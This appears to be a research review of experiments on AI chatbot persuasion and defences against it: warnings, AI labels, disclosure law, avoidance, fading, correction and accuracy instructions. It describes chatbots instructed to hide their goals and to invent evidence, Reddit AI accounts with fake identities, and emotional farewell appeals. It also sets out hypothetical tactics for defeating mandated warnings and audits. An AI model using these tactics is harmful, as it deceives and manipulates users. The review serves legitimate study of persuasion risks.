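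Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%.

The warning's effect looks smaller when the same data are measured in points. The average reduction was 2.06 points, which is only 24% of the control groups' average change of 8.42 points. That isn't a better estimate, because the two calculations weight the issues differently and the 8.42 is very uncertain (0.50 to 16.34). But pooling percentages can exaggerate a warning's effect. If the control group happens to move a lot on one issue, that issue shows a larger percentage reduction and also gets more weight. Drift towards the middle of the scale can make the effect look smaller, because it adds to the control group's change but isn't persuasion. "Roughly half" is a fair summary, but the narrow confidence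 interval suggests more precision than the data support.

The warning seems to have made people warier of the conversation without making them much warier of AI in general. Their trust in generative AI was 0.83 points lower than the control group's on a 100-point scale. That difference could be due to chance, and the interval rules out a reduction of more than about 2.4 points.

### An AI label and a stated purpose

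Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared two kinds of notice in one experiment. They recruited 1,500 UK adults and gave each person one of 60 policies to discuss with a chatbot. Most were policies on which people had changed their views a lot in the *Levers* experiments. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, and the researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign for the policy.

One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge before the chat, then a banner with the same information throughout the chat. The third group's card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and its actual instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Their banner added that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion. Both groups had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds.

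| Notice | Shift from before to after (points) | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | – |
| AI label | 13.1 | none |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 | 50% |

The fuller notice reduced the shift in people's opinions by an estimated 6.77 points, after adjusting for their starting opinions and the policy they discussed. That is 54% of the shift without a notice (confidence interval about 35% to 73%). The estimated effect was a smaller shift on all 60 policies.

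Only 79% of the third group correctly recalled the notice at the end. If the notice helped only the people who remembered it because they had seen it, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points, or roughly two-thirds. A notice that more people remembered might therefore reduce the shift by more than 50%.

#### Why the label failed

The results rule out an effect of the label larger than about 2 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it. But it gave them almost no new information, since 98% of the group without a label also knew they were talking to an AI. In that group, 30% falsely remembered seeing a label.

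Labels on fixed messages have done no better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues (2026) in which labelling persuasive messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. According to Wei and colleagues, labels on synthetic social media content changed what people believed about its origin but hardly changed how they engaged with it.

Labelling a chatbot as an AI might matter more when people would otherwise take it for a human. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, vaccine sceptics were harder to persuade when they thought they were talking to an AI, although the studies on other topics didn't find this.

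#### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, a few days after this experiment ended. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require them to disclose the chatbot's goal. A campaign could therefore comply with this rule by showing the AI label, which made no difference in this experiment, while instructing its chatbot to hide its goal.

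Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's regulation on political advertising as a better model, although its rules don't cover chatbots. It requires advertisers to identify political advertisements and name their sponsors. If they use personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, they also have to explain the main criteria and logic behind the choice.

Explaining how a campaign chose its audience may not protect people much. Carrella and colleagues (2025) found that warning people that an advertisement was targeting them didn't eliminate its persuasive advantage, possibly because people who learn why they were chosen still don't know which claims to doubt. The fuller notice in the chatbot experiment gave participants more information, describing the method as well as the goal. But because it combined several pieces of information, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The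 admission that the chatbot would hide its purpose may account for most of the notice's effect.

### Scrutiny rather than anger

People who saw the fuller notice reported more counterarguing than people who saw only the label, by 0.49 points on a 7-point scale (*d* = 0.31). They also found the chatbot more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards it out of 100. Their anger was only 0.13 points higher (*d* = 0.11), a difference that could be due to chance. It was 0.15 points higher than in the group that saw no notice, which was barely significant before any correction for multiple tests. Average anger was below 2 in every group.

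The notice changed people's thinking much more than their anger, so it seems to have worked mainly by making them scrutinise the arguments rather than through reactance. Wood and Quinn reached a similar conclusion about older warnings.

People answered these questions after giving their final opinion, so some may have reported more objections just to be consistent with it. The transcripts help with this problem because people typed their messages before giving that opinion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched the messages for phrases such as "not convinced" or "I doubt". Of the people who saw the fuller notice, 15.5% used at least one, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice and 7.5% of those who saw the label. People who saw the fuller notice also wrote slightly more messages (3.4 on average instead of 3.0), but that difference is too small to explain why about twice as many of them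 disagreed openly.

Some of the extra arguing therefore happened during the conversation. This doesn't prove that the arguing protected anyone, and most people who saw the notice never typed any of these phrases.

The notice removed half of this chatbot's effect, even though the chatbot had instructions to respond to what people wrote. The older experiments with fixed messages imply a protection rate of about 64%, and both figures are uncertain enough that the true rates could be the same. There is no sign that a warning loses most of its value when the persuader can answer objections, even though answering them should weaken any protection that comes from scrutiny. However, nobody has tested the same warning against both a chatbot and a fixed message.

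One possible reason is that people didn't voice most of their objections, so the chatbot couldn't answer them. Another is that they discounted everything it wrote, as in the earlier example where a lesson weakened all 20 arguments.

The older experiments suggest that warnings do little on topics people don't care about. Participants in the chatbot experiment rated their issue's importance at only about 43 out of 100 on average, yet the notice worked. Writing replies may have made them think about the topic more than listeners in a laboratory would have.

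### A warning that hardly mattered

In a third experiment, telling people the persuader's aim made little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had GPT-4 argue with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The researchers told 132 participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 points among 333 people who had the standard conversation, which gives a protection rate of 17%.

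The difference could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to show whether the warning gave no protection or a modest amount. There is fairly strong evidence that the warning did not halve the usual effect, because the researchers put the probability that the warned group kept at least half of it at 97% or more. Presenting the conversation as a debate also made no detectable difference, with a fall of 11.9 points.

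| Experiment | What people learned | Topic | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be prompted to persuade (some also learned which side) | Political issues | 48% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's purpose and instructions | UK policies | 50% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against their party | Economic misconceptions | 28% |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to change their minds | Conspiracy theories | 17% |

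The two lower rates come from topics on which the evidence, or at least expert opinion, strongly supports the chatbot's position. We would expect this if warnings work by making people scrutinize the arguments. Someone looking hard for flaws will find many more in the case for denser housing, where there are reasonable arguments on both sides, than in the evidence that astronauts landed on the Moon.

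Costello and colleagues also found that belief fell by only 3.8 points when they told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, which supports this explanation. The facts seem to have produced most of the effect, and knowing why someone is presenting a fact doesn't make it false. Orchinik and Rand also expect that warnings may work differently when a chatbot is correcting factual beliefs.

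But the experiments also differed in their warnings and models. The conspiracy believers learned that the AI would try to persuade them, not that it might be selective or hide its purpose, and they talked to an older model. A single experiment that used the same warning on a factual question and a contested policy would show whether the topic explains the gap.

### What the chatbots knew about the warnings

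All of these protection rates may overstate how well warnings work against a persuader that knows about them. In the British experiment, the chatbot's server had no record of which notice each person had seen. Orchinik and Rand don't report whether their chatbots had this information. They say only that the chatbots were instructed to shift people's views. No published experiment seems to have used a persuader that was told someone had read a warning, or one that was trained to overcome warnings.

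A chatbot could try to infer the warning from what people type. Suppose half of all users have seen the fuller notice and the rest have seen nothing. If a user types one of the phrases that the researchers searched for, the chance that the user has seen the notice rises from 50% to

15.5 ÷ (15.5 + 7.1) ≈ 69%

If the user types none of the phrases, the chance that they saw the notice falls only to 48%. The phrases are a weak clue, and about 85% of people who had seen the notice never typed any of them. A language model can detect subtler signs, but its answer would still often be a guess.

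A campaign's chatbot often wouldn't have to guess whether a user had seen the notice. If the law required the notice, every user would have seen it, and the campaign could write that into the chatbot's instructions. The research on warnings suggests several things the chatbot might then do.

In the older experiments, a brief distraction between the warning and the message removed the warning's effect. A chatbot could easily create one by opening with something unrelated, such as a short quiz about the neighbourhood, and a regulator would find it hard to object.

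The chatbot could also be open about its purpose. People who had read the fuller notice expected it to conceal its goal, so it would seem more honest than expected if it began by admitting that it worked for the campaign and then gave the best argument against the plan. They might then scrutinize its later claims less than if they had not been warned. The chatbot could instead attack the warning, as in the metainoculation experiments, but people would already have read the warning by then.

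Nobody has tested these tactics on people who have been warned, so we don't know how much protection would remain. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could easily find out by repeating their experiment with one more group, in which the server does receive the notice and the chatbot has instructions to work around it.

### Notices that people stop reading, or shouldn't believe

Each participant in these experiments had one conversation, right after reading the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the notice's effect may weaken as people get used to it. About a fifth of their participants didn't recall it correctly after a single conversation, even though they had to keep it on screen for ten seconds. Someone who sees the same banner on a campaign chatbot, a bank's help desk and a recipe assistant has little reason to keep reading it. A notice shown only on chatbots instructed to persuade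 would stay informative for longer, but someone would have to decide which chatbots those are.

The companies and campaigns that run the chatbots would probably decide what to disclose, and they might lie or mislead people without lying. Costello and colleagues told one version of their chatbot to inform people rather than persuade them, while still giving facts and arguments against the conspiracy theory. Belief in the theory fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the version told to persuade. A campaign could give its chatbot similar instructions and a one-sided set of facts, then truthfully disclose that it had told the chatbot only to inform. The notice would reassure people, and the chatbot might be just as persuasive.

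Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor who read only the instructions would miss the problem in this example. It would be safer to test the chatbot's effect on people's opinions, or at least to check whether it leaves out the main opposing arguments.

Campaigns also have a reason to avoid disclosing their chatbot's purpose and instructions. People who saw this information rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a 7-point scale than people who saw only the label, and were 0.35 points more in favour of penalising the campaign. The label alone had no such effect. Unless every campaign has to disclose its chatbot's purpose, one that does will be less persuasive and lose more goodwill than one that doesn't.

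### The cost to honest persuasion

In the British experiment, an automated check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, and the share was similar in all three groups. The fuller notice therefore halved the effect of a chatbot whose claims were nearly all accurate. If a health service disclosed the purpose of a vaccination chatbot, the chatbot's effect might fall by as much.

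People who resisted weren't necessarily making a mistake. Accurate claims can still be one-sided, and on a contested policy it is reasonable to hold back when one side has picked all the facts. Resistance is more clearly harmful when it leaves people with a false belief. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warning preserved some economic misconceptions.

The results on conspiracy theories are more encouraging. If warnings reduce a persuader's effect by about half on contested issues but by much less when the evidence is overwhelming, that is roughly what we want from them. The evidence for this pattern comes largely from one group of 132 people. Even if it holds up, it wouldn't show that people can tell a truthful chatbot from one that invents plausible figures. To test that, researchers would have to attach the same warning to an accurate chatbot and a misleading one on the same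 issue.

A fixed notice is badly suited to making this distinction because people read it before the chatbot makes any claims. An adviser that reads each message as it arrives, like the one Wachowiak and colleagues tested, has a better chance of doing so.

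## Defences that work outside the conversation

The woman in the housing example can ignore the campaign's chatbot, close the window after two messages, or wait a month before she makes up her mind. Other people can correct what it told her or restrict what it can claim. These defences don't require her to find a good answer before her next reply, so quick rebuttals help a persuader less against them. But it can change when, where and under what name it reaches her.

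### Never having the conversation

Most chatbot experiments pay people to discuss an issue the researchers chose. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let users decide whether the issue came up. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had one conversation openly meant to persuade them.

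Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by about 0.9 points out of 100 (0.034 standard deviations), while the single open conversation moved them by about 9.7 points (0.36 standard deviations). On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance could easily explain the shift from secret persuasion.

Hiding the aim may have weakened the persuasion, or the policy may rarely have come up. The average effect of 0.034 would mean that only about 9% of users met a hidden argument if it worked as well as the open conversation, or about 19% if it worked half as well. Kalla's two persuasive chatbots differed in both respects, so to separate the explanations, researchers would need to count how often people discussed the policy or add a fourth group asked to discuss it with the secretive chatbot.

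Other experiments suggest that secrecy was not the main problem. Revealing the chatbot's purpose halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, and in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found no sign that people were easier to persuade when they knew the aim. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to consult an AI about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Advisers with secret instructions to promote a worse option raised the odds of people preferring it by roughly 5 to 8 times. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of people still called these advisers helpful.

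Those people had asked for advice on the decision the AI was meant to influence. Kalla's chatbot had to fit its arguments into conversations about other topics, which probably left room for fewer claims. The effect of some arguments may also have faded before the final survey, whereas the open conversation came at the end. Low exposure is still the most likely main reason for the tiny effect, but these differences may have contributed.

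Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument about politics. That is reasonable for policies that people seldom mention to a chatbot, but less reassuring for shopping, health or money, which people bring up themselves. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied hidden commercial aims by having 2,012 people choose a book with a search engine or a chatbot. When people are already using a chatbot to shop, a sponsor doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up.

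A political persuader could also stop waiting for its topic to come up. If the woman asked for help with her household budget, a chatbot could mention rents and then bring up the housing plan. Such detours would expose more people to the argument but also make the chatbot's aim easier to notice.

### Who agrees to talk

A campaign that is open about its chatbot first has to get people to use it. The psychologist David Rand calls this a high bar in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. If a chatbot moved each of those 73 people by 10 points, the average shift across all 8,000 would be about 0.09 points.

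Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a broader version of this argument. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that out-persuades human experts in studies, so we should expect to see its effects in the world, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. The argument is stronger for open campaigns than for covert ones, because covert campaigns succeed partly by leaving no evidence.

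Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, examined how people judge such a conversation before having it. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they considered highly important. The campaign wanted either to inform or to persuade them, and used either a human or a chatbot.

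People in both countries found persuasive outreach less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom than informational outreach. They also thought worse of the organization behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. On all five measures, they rated outreach by a chatbot worse than outreach by a human. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute the dislike of persuasion to reactance, and the dislike of chatbots mainly to a sense that machines shouldn't be the ones holding political conversations.

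Their sixth measure was willingness to take part, which matters most for exposure. Persuasive intent lowered it in the UK, but not reliably in the US. Using a chatbot didn't reliably lower it in either country. People may therefore disapprove of a campaign's chatbot and still talk to it, although they may respond differently to a real invitation than to an imagined one.

The result also suggests that reactance may keep people who feel a campaign is threatening their freedom from ever starting the conversation. Chatbot experiments can easily miss this effect because their participants have already agreed to talk. Researchers who measure low anger afterwards still don't know how many people would have stayed away.

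Avoidance may also mainly protect the people who were least likely to be persuaded, if those who decline to talk to a chatbot are the ones who distrust AI. In four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, both toward and away from conspiracy beliefs. But frequent users of AI were harder to persuade than others, and they may be the people most willing to talk to a chatbot.

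An adaptive campaign could reduce people's dislike of being persuaded by describing its outreach as information. It can also contact people who haven't visited its website. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that American campaigns are experimenting with AI to text with more voters than before, sometimes to persuade them. The woman might never open the housing chatbot but answer a text asking what worries her about the plan.

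### When nobody knows there is a chatbot

People can only refuse to talk to a chatbot if they know it is one. In an experiment on Reddit, researchers used AI accounts to join discussions without telling the other users. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments that the researchers released. The accounts claimed professional expertise, described personal traumas, and posed as members of racial, religious or political groups. These invented identities let the accounts tell the kind of personal story that had worked better for canvassers than arguments.

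Moderators and users objected to the hidden automation, the false identities and the profiling of people without their consent, but the experiment had already finished. Readers who would have refused to discuss a painful subject with a machine never had that choice. They also couldn't apply what they knew about chatbots, for example that chatbots can write moving stories about things that never happened to them.

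Disclosure rules help only when the persuader follows them or someone enforces them. Forum users could protect themselves a little by giving less weight to strangers' life stories, but they would then also discount true stories from real people. A platform is better placed to act because it can look for automated accounts across thousands of discussions. The persuader could best avoid detection by posting less often from each account and varying its style, but this would slow it down.

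### Leaving early

Once a conversation has started, the simplest defence is to end it. In the example with 20 arguments, the woman's five answers didn't protect her from the chatbot, because it had time to replace every argument she rebutted. If she leaves after its second message, she moves 4 points instead of 8, even without any answers. With her answers, an average of 1.5 of the two arguments work, so she moves 3 points. Her answers then remove a quarter of the shift, as they did against the leaflet.

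A real chatbot puts several claims into each message, so leaving early may help less. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims over an average of 6.5 turns, or about 11 in two turns. When the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies, it made about 12 in a whole conversation and kept about 70% of its effect. If 11 claims work about as well as 12, leaving after two messages would prevent only about 30% of the effect. The true figure may be higher, because the AI has less chance to answer objections in two messages than in a full conversation.

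A persuader can also try to stop people from leaving. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) notes that emotional appeals when users say goodbye can prolong their use of AI companions, which are chatbots treated as friends or partners. For example, a companion might write that it feels abandoned. According to reactance theory, some users will resent this because it threatens their freedom to leave.

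Resentment doesn't necessarily end the conversation, though. Users can restore their freedom to leave most directly by closing the window, but they might first type an angry reply or defend their decision, which gives the chatbot another turn. Reactance would then prolong the conversation while lowering the user's opinion of the chatbot, so researchers who study farewell appeals should measure anger and time in the conversation separately.

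A housing chatbot has no friendship to appeal to, but it could offer the woman one more fact about her own street whenever she seemed about to go. She could guard against this by deciding beforehand how long to stay, or by using a timer that closes the window.

### Waiting

Much of a chatbot's persuasive effect fades over time without any effort from the person. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points after five weeks. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a similar follow-up by Lin and colleagues, whose chatbots discussed elections with voters. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, which had the longest delay, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

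| Experiment | Delay | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36–42% |
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* | Five weeks | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues | Some weeks | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | 15% |

If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months. The 15% in the last row suggests that the fading slows and that a small part of the change lasts, although the experiments used different models and issues. The remaining 1.9 points are close to the lasting effect of about 2 points that Kalla and Broockman found for deep canvassing on immigration. The AI's initial effect was much larger, but its advantage over a human canvasser may be small after half a year.

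Waiting before making a decision is a defence because the effect of persuasion can fade, and it works even for someone who lost every argument with the chatbot. Waiting may also weaken the effect of a chatbot that was accurate. Inoculation fades too, so someone who waits a month may be less prepared for the next message.

A persuader that knows its effect will fade can talk to people the day before they vote. It can also ask for something irreversible during the conversation, such as a donation, before any of the effect has worn off. The simplest answer to fading is to come back. Suppose a chatbot adds 10 points every month, and 40% of the total shift survives until the next conversation. The shift will settle at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next one:

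10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17

This assumes that people keep agreeing to talk and that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. Neither is likely for a campaign, but an assistant that someone uses every day would at least have repeated opportunities to persuade them.

### Correcting the damage

False beliefs may also fade, but someone can try to correct them sooner. In the four experiments by Costello and colleagues, 3,996 Americans each talked to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot argued for or against the theory. In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The second experiment used standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards, and the results were similar (a rise of 11.9 and a fall of 12.9).

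The researchers then debriefed the people who had heard the case for the theory, telling them that the AI had misled them. A second chatbot rebutted each of the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below.

The correction more than reversed the damage, but it left people believing the theory more than they would have after accurate information alone. In the first experiment, people whose chatbot argued against the theory from the start ended about 12 points below their starting level, twice the drop among people who were misled and then corrected. In the second experiment, the gap was nearly 10 points. Some of this may be because the correction only rebutted false claims, rather than making the whole case against the theory.

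These conditions were also close to ideal for a correction. The researchers corrected participants immediately and knew exactly which falsehoods each one had heard, and participants had good reason to believe researchers who admitted to misleading them. Outside an experiment, a fact-checker usually has no record of a private chat. The persuader could also warn people that officials will soon deny its claims, much as a metainoculation message discredits an inoculation in advance.

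People can also get help during the conversation. In a 120-person experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, private advice from a second model more than halved a manipulative chatbot's success. However, a persuader could try to move the discussion to an app where the second model isn't available.

People are also careful about what they repeat, which may limit how far a false belief spreads. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the chat. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 promoted the theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, which could be chance, even though private belief rose by more than 20 points out of 100. However, participants had to write the posts themselves, whereas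 a persuader could supply a finished post for people to share.

### Restricting the persuader

The most direct protection acts on the model before anyone talks to it. Costello and colleagues tried this in their third experiment, described earlier, by instructing GPT-4o to make only accurate claims. When it promoted a conspiracy theory, it raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. When it argued against a theory, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, about the same as without the instruction. Unlike a general warning, the instruction weakened misleading persuasion much more than honest persuasion.

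The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the chatbot promoted the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of the usual effect. The weaker arguments account for roughly 4 of the 7 points that the instruction removed, and the conversations in which the chatbot didn't promote the theory account for about 3.

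A more capable persuader might not change sides by accident. If it always argued for the theory using selected true facts, it would, by the comparison, keep nearly two-thirds of its effect. Such facts are also hard to correct, because a fact-checker who examines them one at a time will find nothing false. A better restriction would cover the conclusion as well as the individual claims, but someone would have to decide which conclusions are misleading. That is feasible when the conclusion is that the Moon landing was faked, but much harder when it concerns a housing plan.

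Developers can build some of this restraint into a model. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence:

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others. The other three models show that a capable model doesn't develop this restraint automatically. A campaign could also easily get around it by switching to one of those three, or by removing a model's safeguards through further training, as the researchers did for their first experiment.
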